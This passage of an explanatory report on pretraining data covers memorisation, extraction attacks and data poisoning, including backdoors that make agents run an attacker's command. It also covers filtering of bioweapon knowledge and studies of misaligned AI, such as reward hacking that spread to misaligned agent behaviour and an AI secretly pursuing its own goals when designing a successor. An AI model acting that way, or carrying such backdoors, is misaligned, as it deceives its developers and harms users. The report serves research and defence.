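The researchers checked whether models did better on common concepts only because the training data contained near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images and retrained the models. Accuracy fell substantially, but the models still did better on common concepts. So did models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

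These checks do not rule out that some rare concepts are hard for reasons other than rarity. On "Let It Wag!", a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. One of the concepts is the wormsnake, which people might also confuse with other snakes. The gap was smaller for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on this test for every extra point on ImageNet.

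### Prejudice and toxic text

Web data also teaches a model which descriptions people attach to which groups. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces. The labels were combinations of seven racial categories and two sexes, plus "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal" and the names of three apes. CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all the faces, about 14% of Black people's faces, and fewer than 8% of the faces in every other group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

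CLIP gave crime labels to 24.9% of White faces, 16.4% of Black faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces, which does not match the stereotype one might expect. This may be partly because captions seldom mention that a person is white. CLIP correctly identified the race of only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of other faces, so a label such as "white man" may have matched too weakly to outscore the other labels.

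The results also depended on which other labels were available. CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35% of children aged three to nine. When the researchers added the label "child", the share fell to 4.3%. Anyone can write new labels for CLIP, so its developers cannot test every combination in advance. For photographs of members of the US Congress, CLIP's more confident labels were sensible, such as "lawmaker". When the researchers also accepted labels with a probability as low as 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

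Human labelling does not prevent such problems. Paullada and colleagues describe audits that found millions of images of people under offensive categories in ImageNet, including racial slurs. In a dataset for training detectors of toxic comments, words for queer identities appeared disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. A filter trained on those labels could easily remove ordinary writing by and about gay people, as C4's blocklist did. But an auditor can read through a labelled dataset's list of categories and ask for the worst to be removed, as happened with ImageNet, whereas a web corpus has no such list.

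RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from English web text, is a common test for language models. A model continues each sentence, and software scores the result for insults, threats and similar content. GPT-2 and other base models sometimes produced toxic text even from harmless openings. Post-training reduces toxic output but does not remove everything a model has learned about groups. When a prompt asked for respectful language, OpenAI's InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3, but it was not significantly better on two tests of social stereotypes. One likely reason is that a contractor comparing two answers can easily see an insult, while a stereotype may show up only as a pattern across hundreds of answers.

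### Interpolating or combining

Some researchers conclude from such results that models mostly interpolate, meaning they do well on inputs close to their training examples and badly on others. CLIP's result on MNIST supports this view. It classified only 88% of the handwritten digits correctly, whereas LeNet-5 exceeded 99% in 1998. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training images and found almost none that resembled MNIST's. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of poor generalisation and instead relies on a dataset so varied that most inputs will be familiar.

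Others think that models combine what they have learned into skills that no training example shows. Older robustness tests are poor evidence for this because they blur pictures or add noise, and the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead uses six distortions that seldom occur naturally. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles, each showing an unrelated image of a similar colour. Another cuts it into bent vertical strips. The researchers tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also had 19 people classify distorted pictures in a laboratory after seeing each for 2.5 seconds. Many models struggled, but the best matched or beat the best people. The pictures showed ordinary objects such as dogs and chairs, so the models had to recognise familiar things in a form they had probably never seen.

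*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested combinations more directly, using pictures of several objects that CLIP had seen separately in pretraining but never together. How often each object appeared in the pretraining data predicted how well CLIP handled the combination.

This suggests that both sides are partly right. Models can combine familiar parts in new ways, but they do it better when the parts are common. They seem to do much worse when a part is missing from the training data, as when the CLIP model trained only on photographs was tested on drawings. It is unclear how far this applies to current language models, because most of these experiments used image models. Reinforcement learning also gives language models practice at problems whose solutions they have not copied from the web.

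### Finding out what a model can do

A developer chooses the corpus, the size of the model and the loss function, but cannot tell from these which skills the model will learn. Scaling laws can forecast the loss, but not whether the model will be able to translate Welsh or find a flaw in a program. Radford and colleagues warned that models like CLIP and GPT-3 may have many abilities that nobody discovers until they run the right test. OpenAI had not trained CLIP for surveillance, but a user could type in the names of people or activities as categories, so OpenAI tested it on security-camera footage and on recognising celebrities.

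Dangerous capabilities arise in the same way. A model trained on chemistry textbooks and discussions of software flaws learns some chemistry and some hacking, whether or not the developer wants it to. Finding out which harmful tasks it can carry out therefore requires purpose-built tests after training, and these cover only the tasks that somebody thought to test. A low score may mean only that the testers asked in the wrong way. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of naming categories for CLIP and found that the choice changed its accuracy substantially.

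A developer who knows the training corpus could use document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues to guess which hazardous facts a model is unlikely to know. But if models can combine parts that are common in the corpus, a model might work out a harmful procedure that no document describes. A model also doesn't need to remember a rare fact if it can look it up. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a simple Wikipedia search to each question, their models no longer did badly on rare facts. A model tested without a search tool may therefore seem less capable than it will be with one.

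## Text that models memorise and text that attackers plant

Nobody can read all of a modern training set. Reading 260 billion tokens at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 1,500 years, and many corpora are far larger. Filters remove gibberish and advertising, but they may keep a well-written page that contains somebody's phone number, or one that an attacker wrote to change how a future model behaves. If the developer keeps the corpus private, outsiders can't search it for such pages.

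### Extractable text

Whether a model has memorised a passage depends partly on how much of the passage the tester supplies. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, therefore define memorisation relative to a prompt. A string s is extractable from a model f with k tokens of context if there is a string p, k tokens long, such that

- p followed by s appears in the training data of f, and
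- f produces s when given p, choosing the most likely token at every step.

Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

The team tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced those 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. Heavily repeated passages are rare in a random sample, so the team included many of them. The resulting percentages show what makes text easier to extract, but not how much of the Pile a model has memorised.

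Extraction was more likely with larger models, more copies of a passage in the Pile, and longer prompts. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, but the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

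To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a passage ends, Carlini and colleagues gave passages from GPT-Neo's training data to GPT-2, which had learned from different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memory. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same effects of model size and prompt length in another family of open models, with up to 12 billion parameters.

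Carlini and colleagues estimated from a random sample that at least 1% of the Pile, roughly 8 gigabytes of text, was extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2. An earlier study, which did not use passages from the training set as prompts, had identified only 600 memorised examples in GPT-2. The models and methods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from access to the training data. Some memorised text appears only after a long and exact prompt, and the team knew of no way to find it all without such prompts. The need for these prompts protects people from accidental leaks, but it also means that outsiders cannot properly audit a model whose corpus is private.

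### What deduplication leaves behind

Removing repeated text reduces memorisation up to a point. Carlini and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4 and others on deduplicated versions of it. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, removing exact repeats cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies, and passages with at least 408 copies were still the easiest to extract. The team's explanation is that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some near-copies. If a text has thousands of slightly different versions online, plenty may remain.

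Developers may also keep some duplicates because doing so improves the model, as the FineWeb team did. Repetition strongly increases memorisation, so that choice probably made the repeated pages easier to extract from the model.

OPT, a family of models from Meta, was trained on deduplicated data that overlapped with the Pile. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Careful curation may have prevented memorisation, or the training set may have differed enough to change which texts the model memorised. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right without access to OPT's data.

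A stronger protection, differential privacy, limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. It works well for a private message that appears once, but it does not stop the model from memorising text that appears many times. It also makes training slower and usually produces a worse model.

### Books and personal data

Most people use models that have been through post-training. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that these models can still recite their training data. They recovered gigabytes of training text from open models without knowing the training sets in advance, and they also recovered training text from ChatGPT. Post-training had made ChatGPT's memorised text harder to reach without removing it, so the model recited little in normal use but emitted training data 150 times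 as often under their attack.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) later measured how well models could continue short passages taken from throughout whole books. Meta's Llama 3 and later versions had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers had expected in the worst case. The heavily memorised books included novels still in copyright. The researchers then reconstructed one such book by giving a model a single opening passage and letting it continue.

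*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books. It extracted long stretches of some books, although the output often diverged from the original after part of the first chapter. The paper calls its results a loose lower bound on memorisation and does not rank the models, because the outcome depended on the book, the model and the details of each run. Fourteen books are too few to estimate how much of a typical book a model has memorised.

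Models' memorisation of books is a poor guide to their memorisation of personal data, because a famous novel exists online in many copies and quotations, while a private address may appear on one page. In the fairly small models that Carlini and colleagues studied, text that appeared only once could rarely be extracted. But they expected much larger models to memorise text that appeared only a few times, and earlier attacks had recovered phone numbers and other personal information.

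The share of extractable text is also a weak measure of privacy risk. A test that requires 50 matching tokens can miss a phone number, which is much shorter, and does not count an address that a model reveals in different wording. The share also ignores how sensitive the text is, although one leaked medical record could do more harm than a thousand reproduced software licences.

### How planted text gets into a corpus

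Repetition also matters for data poisoning, which is placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Much of the research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so, and found two weaknesses in how web data is distributed.

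Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images. By then, a domain may have expired and been bought by someone else, who can change the images. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten such datasets and found that in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each, with older datasets generally more exposed. Some known attacks needed to alter only 0.01% of a dataset, although they required control of the captions as well as the images.

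Other datasets are snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made during those minutes keeps the altered page. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They notified Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six of the datasets adopted a check that each downloaded file still matches the original.

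Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would survive the rest of the pipeline. They studied public comment sections, using pages that Common Crawl had already collected so as not to affect live websites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters used for Dolma 3 kept 5.5% of those. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the final corpus is therefore

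0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This estimate is probably too high for a real campaign, because it assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments and that moderators remove nothing. Still, 0.13% of a web crawl is a lot of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

### A near-constant number of documents

Most earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text. On this assumption, larger models looked safer because an attacker would have to write much more text.

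In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested a fixed number of planted documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

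The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. By the end of training, the increase was above 200 for every model size. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data at 20 training tokens per parameter.

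| Model parameters | Training tokens | Planted share | One planted token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

The share fell more than 20-fold with little change in the effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They found it again when they poisoned fine-tuning data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for the language switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

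One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response. Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the planted share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

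Δ ≈ Cε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 0.5, for example, cutting the share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore gains much less from a few hundred documents than one who wants a single triggered behaviour.

The 250-document result has a narrow scope. Anthropic says the experiments used "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish is easy to produce and measure, but a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones. In a mixture of 6 trillion tokens, like the one for Olmo 3, the same documents would make up one token in 14 million, a far smaller share than any the team tested.

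Getting 250 documents into a corpus is also harder than writing them. At Graf and colleagues' success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. This estimate favours the attacker, because the comments Graf and colleagues planted averaged fewer than 40 words and Souly's documents were far longer.

### Whether planted behaviour survives post-training

A backdoor matters to users only if it is still there when the developer releases the model. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching model further on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor may have no examples that counter it. The team cites earlier research in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, while backdoors that made models comply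 with harmful requests mostly did not.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through a full training process. The team trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from planted text. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The team ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the command appeared at least once. The table shows the results for the more effective of two kinds of planted document.

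| Model parameters | Trigger that occurs in ordinary text | Trigger that almost never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count an agent as misbehaving if it does so in any of 32 attempts, so they are higher than the risk in a single attempt. If an agent misbehaves with probability p each time, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^32, which is 93% when p is 8%. An 8% rate would still be very serious for an agent that many people use every day. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

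These results do not show that 250 documents could take over an agent. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When they planted only 2,500, with the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably caused gibberish in Souly's experiments. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many planted documents gave 0.8%, so neither number is precise. All the models were trained on the same amount of clean text, so the experiment did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training set grows.

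The backdoors became stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions became weaker. They planted text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then trained the models to follow instructions using clean data. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Instruction training may correct an opinion more easily than a response to a rare trigger, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

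### Defences

Checking that files have not changed protects a dataset only if the original files were harmless, and the check can reject harmless edits such as resizing an image. For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggest saving pages in a random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to reverse bad edits. Neither measure protects against a misleading edit that nobody reverses.

Filtering is difficult because a few hundred documents may be enough to poison a model, so a filter that catches 99% of a large campaign could still fail. Some developers already use models to rewrite web text, which might remove triggers as a side effect. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of a page. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting fine-tuning examples before training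 was more successful, both against triggered backdoors and against other kinds of poisoning. Rewriting a fine-tuning set also takes less computation than rewriting a web corpus, because the set is much smaller.

Other defences work on the model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes extra training that neutralises backdoors even when the defender doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned models for testing detection methods when the investigator cannot see the training data but knows what kind of behaviour to look for. Some of these models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to prompt into breaking their rules, which could alert an investigator. But Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents showed no loss of ability on standard tests, so investigators cannot rely on such signs.

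For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking each command before it runs, limiting what the agent can access, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These controls do not depend on finding the planted documents, but they would do nothing about a chatbot that had learned to recommend one company over another.

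## Choosing pretraining data to make models safer

Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about making a weapon, but the model may still contain the answers, just as ChatGPT retained memorised text that it rarely output in normal use. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, since nobody can extract information that a model never learned. Experiments suggest that this works fairly well for specialised facts. For tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests, adding suitable text seems to work better than removing unsuitable text.

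### A filter for dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same architecture and amount of training but different data filters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text from DataComp-LM, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialist material.

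The full filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched every pretraining document for technical terms that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, had extracted from papers on potentially dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Building and running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training one model.

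The strictest version left out the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. That was about nine times the 0.94% removed when the team used the classifier and dropped only documents it rated more likely than not to be dangerous, and many of the extra documents were probably harmless. For most experiments with the classifier, the team set a very cautious threshold of about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless pages to missing dangerous ones.

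The classifier could also miss relevant text, because its expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers and the same knowledge might appear in a lecture or a news story. To reduce this problem, the team had a model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added the rewritten versions to the classifier's training data.

A filter may still work if it misses a few documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that models seldom learn a fact from a handful of documents, so removing most of the documents about a technique could prevent a small model from learning it. Larger models learn more from rare text and would probably need a stricter filter.

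### What the filtered models knew

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless, such as the properties of viruses used to carry genes into cells. The questions are a proxy, meant to show whether a model has the kind of background knowledge that a more dangerous task would require. The team did not test whether the models could help anyone build a weapon.

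Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. The first dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions. The second never showed the model the options together. Instead, a program measured the probability the model gave each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice.

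The table shows results for the unfiltered model and three filtered ones. The last column is the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
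| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the options were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They still beat chance by 9 or 10 points when the prompt included all the options, perhaps because some clues remained in the wording. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

However, these general tests would not reveal every loss. Gene therapy also uses viruses to carry genes into cells, and vaccine developers need to know how pathogens spread. A model that lacks the knowledge to help an attacker may also be unable to help people working on defences.

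### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal values when it processes harmful text. The two methods did about equally well in ordinary tests. But when they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve.

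The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subjects. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards did. This was still a small attack, which took about 17 hours on two advanced chips and used roughly 0.06% as many tokens as the original training.

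The team admits that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more, but expects good training data to be harder to get, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. That sum also covered writing the questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so an attacker might gather similar ones for much less. Nobody has measured how much effort it would take to assemble truly dangerous material, or how well a model would learn from it.

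Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

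O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could find the information directly. This argument is less convincing for an agent that can find and combine papers that a novice would not understand. For models that run only on a company's own computers, though, the weakness could be useful, because the company could let vetted researchers use the model with a database of sensitive papers while other users got only the filtered model.

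The team also trained models on false biology, to misinform them rather than just leave them ignorant. This often raised their scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the wording of the answers.

### Facts and tendencies

Earlier attempts to filter out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, such as an unfamiliar laboratory protocol, which a model cannot easily guess. They suggest it does not work for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specialist knowledge. This hypothesis fits the existing results, but nobody has tested it directly.

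Image generators show a similar limit. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violence, nudity or weapons. They generated 10,000 pictures with each version, and 90% of the prompts were attempts to get something unsafe. A classifier judged 26.4% of the pictures unsafe when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% when 1.2% were, and still 16.6% when none were. Harmless prompts led to unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time with every training collection.

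To check whether the model's unsafe pictures came from unsafe images that the filter had missed, the researchers trained it again using only images that four different classifiers all considered safe. The share of unsafe pictures it generated fell only to 13.6%. The original training images were mostly the output of other image generators, so the researchers also tried filtered photographs and other real images from the web, and the share rose to 23.1%. They concluded that the model can probably combine safe things into unsafe scenes. For example, a model that can draw people, knives and injuries separately may be able to draw a stabbing without having seen a picture of one.

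Filtering helped most with nudity and sexual content, where a model has to learn what something looks like. It made no clear difference to hateful images or self-harm, which depend more on context. Again with no unsafe training images, replacing the part of the system that interprets the prompt with one trained for safety cut the share of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 9.6%.

The number of unsafe pictures generated depended mainly on the proportion of unsafe images in the training data. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to more unsafe pictures in a collection of one million than in one of eight million. A filter for common harmful content can therefore help even if it misses some, unlike a filter for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, which depended on the number of planted documents.

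Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe. This raised the share of generated pictures that were unsafe for every model, including the one trained without unsafe images, where it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Fine-tuning may have made the pictures more realistic, and therefore more likely to count as unsafe. The model trained without unsafe images was still safer than the one trained on the most, but the gap shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The exact figures depend on the classifier. The four disagreed by a factor of about two on how many pictures were unsafe, but agreed on which training collections were worse.

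### When to introduce safety data

Developers could rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it, since a model may need some understanding of such text to reject it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce the rewritten text, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote some harmful pages as explanations of why an action was dangerous, and the worst as requests followed by refusals. In one version, they also marked harmful passages with special tokens.

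One model trained on this material from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before the material was added, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. When the base models generated text in the usual way, the fourth was the least safe, and the two that added the material at 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, adding it at about 20% worked best.

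The best time to introduce the safety data changed when the researchers used the special tokens during generation to drop possible continuations that the model itself associated with harm. Starting at the beginning of training then usually worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tokens meant. But starting 20% or 60% of the way through was better against prompts with endings optimised to defeat refusals. A developer therefore needs to know how people will use a model before choosing when to introduce the safety data.

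Models that started earlier also saw more of the rewritten text, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because more of this text did not always produce a safer model. Starting early did not reduce general ability. The experiment used only one fairly small model size, so the best starting points of 20% and 60% may not be the best for larger systems.

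### What developers say they filter

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has removed a narrow set of weapons papers or a large part of biology.

China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, describes its approach more fully in *JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The company's safety filter removes pornography, political content, illegal content and advertising, among other things. Few people would call all of these unsafe, and including politics shows how much a safety filter depends on who defines its categories.

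China Mobile also attached information to its training documents, such as their date, source and possible safety risks. A model could then learn that a claim came from an unreliable website. The company continued training an earlier model on 1.5 trillion tokens of this annotated data. The resulting model scored 1.79% higher on average than a similar-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family on tests of safety and trustworthiness. The two models differ in many other ways, including their post-training, so this comparison is weak evidence that the added information helped.

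In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures include the effect of safety post-training, so they cannot show how much any choice of pretraining data contributed. They are also less reassuring because Beam is an open-weight model, and users can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. A refusal rate alone does not measure that risk. Experiments like *Deep Ignorance* address it by attacking a model's safeguards after its release.

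### Writing about AI as training data

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about how AI systems might deceive people. A base model imitates the kind of author its prompt suggests, so a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" may lead it to draw on the writing about AI in its training data. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that training on stories of misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users, makes models more likely to act that way.

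Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*, by training models with different amounts of text about AI. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. For a second model, they used a blocklist to remove 9.3% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well when they faced similar choices.

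The team tested the models on 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow its developers' goals or secretly follow its own. The test questions came from articles and textbooks about AI safety, but the team wrote matching synthetic documents only for the article questions. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

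| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the first and third models may have had little consistent preference on the article questions. The extra stories of misaligned AI made no difference on the textbook questions, so the evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Removing text about AI also helped, but the blocklist removed neutral and positive discussion as well as negative, so it is unclear which removal was responsible.

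The team had written an average of about 2,800 aligned documents for each article question, so the fall to 9% on those questions is unsurprising. The fall to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, because the model had not seen documents based on them. But in both sets the model chooses between two described actions, and it could learn to recognise the answer that sounds responsible without behaving responsibly when carrying out a task.

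### Whether the effect lasts

Tice's team gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one, possibly because it had learned to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which made that behaviour easier to train away. But when the team added such stories only near the end of base training, some of the harm persisted.

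Developers could use the method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding stories of aligned AI only in the last 1% of base training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout. Adding them late took about a tenth as much synthetic text. The stories lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points, although the team could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much of the drop was due to chance.

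The post-training was also weaker than a leading company's. Its safety examples mainly covered toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Training aimed at those behaviours might remove much of the difference between the models. Tice and colleagues did not try the reinforcement learning that companies now use on a large scale, and their models were too small to carry out long tasks.

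Good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to behaviour in agentic tasks. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well on chat-like prompts but not when it worked as an agent. The misalignment had developed from reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers could prevent reward hacking from leading to this misalignment by first training the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being a bad AI. This suggests that text can change what a model infers from later training, as well as how it behaves at the start.

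The stories about aligned AI used by Tice and colleagues did not offer the same protection. When the team fine-tuned their models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, it still spread to other situations.

Some text about AI may be worth removing even if good examples matter more than bad ones. For instance, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is not being monitored. Authors can mark such documents with canary strings, unique codes that let developers find and exclude them. But a model that has never read about monitoring would be less useful to researchers trying to improve monitoring, the same difficulty that filtering creates for vaccine research.

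## How training data is documented, from datasheets to disclosure laws

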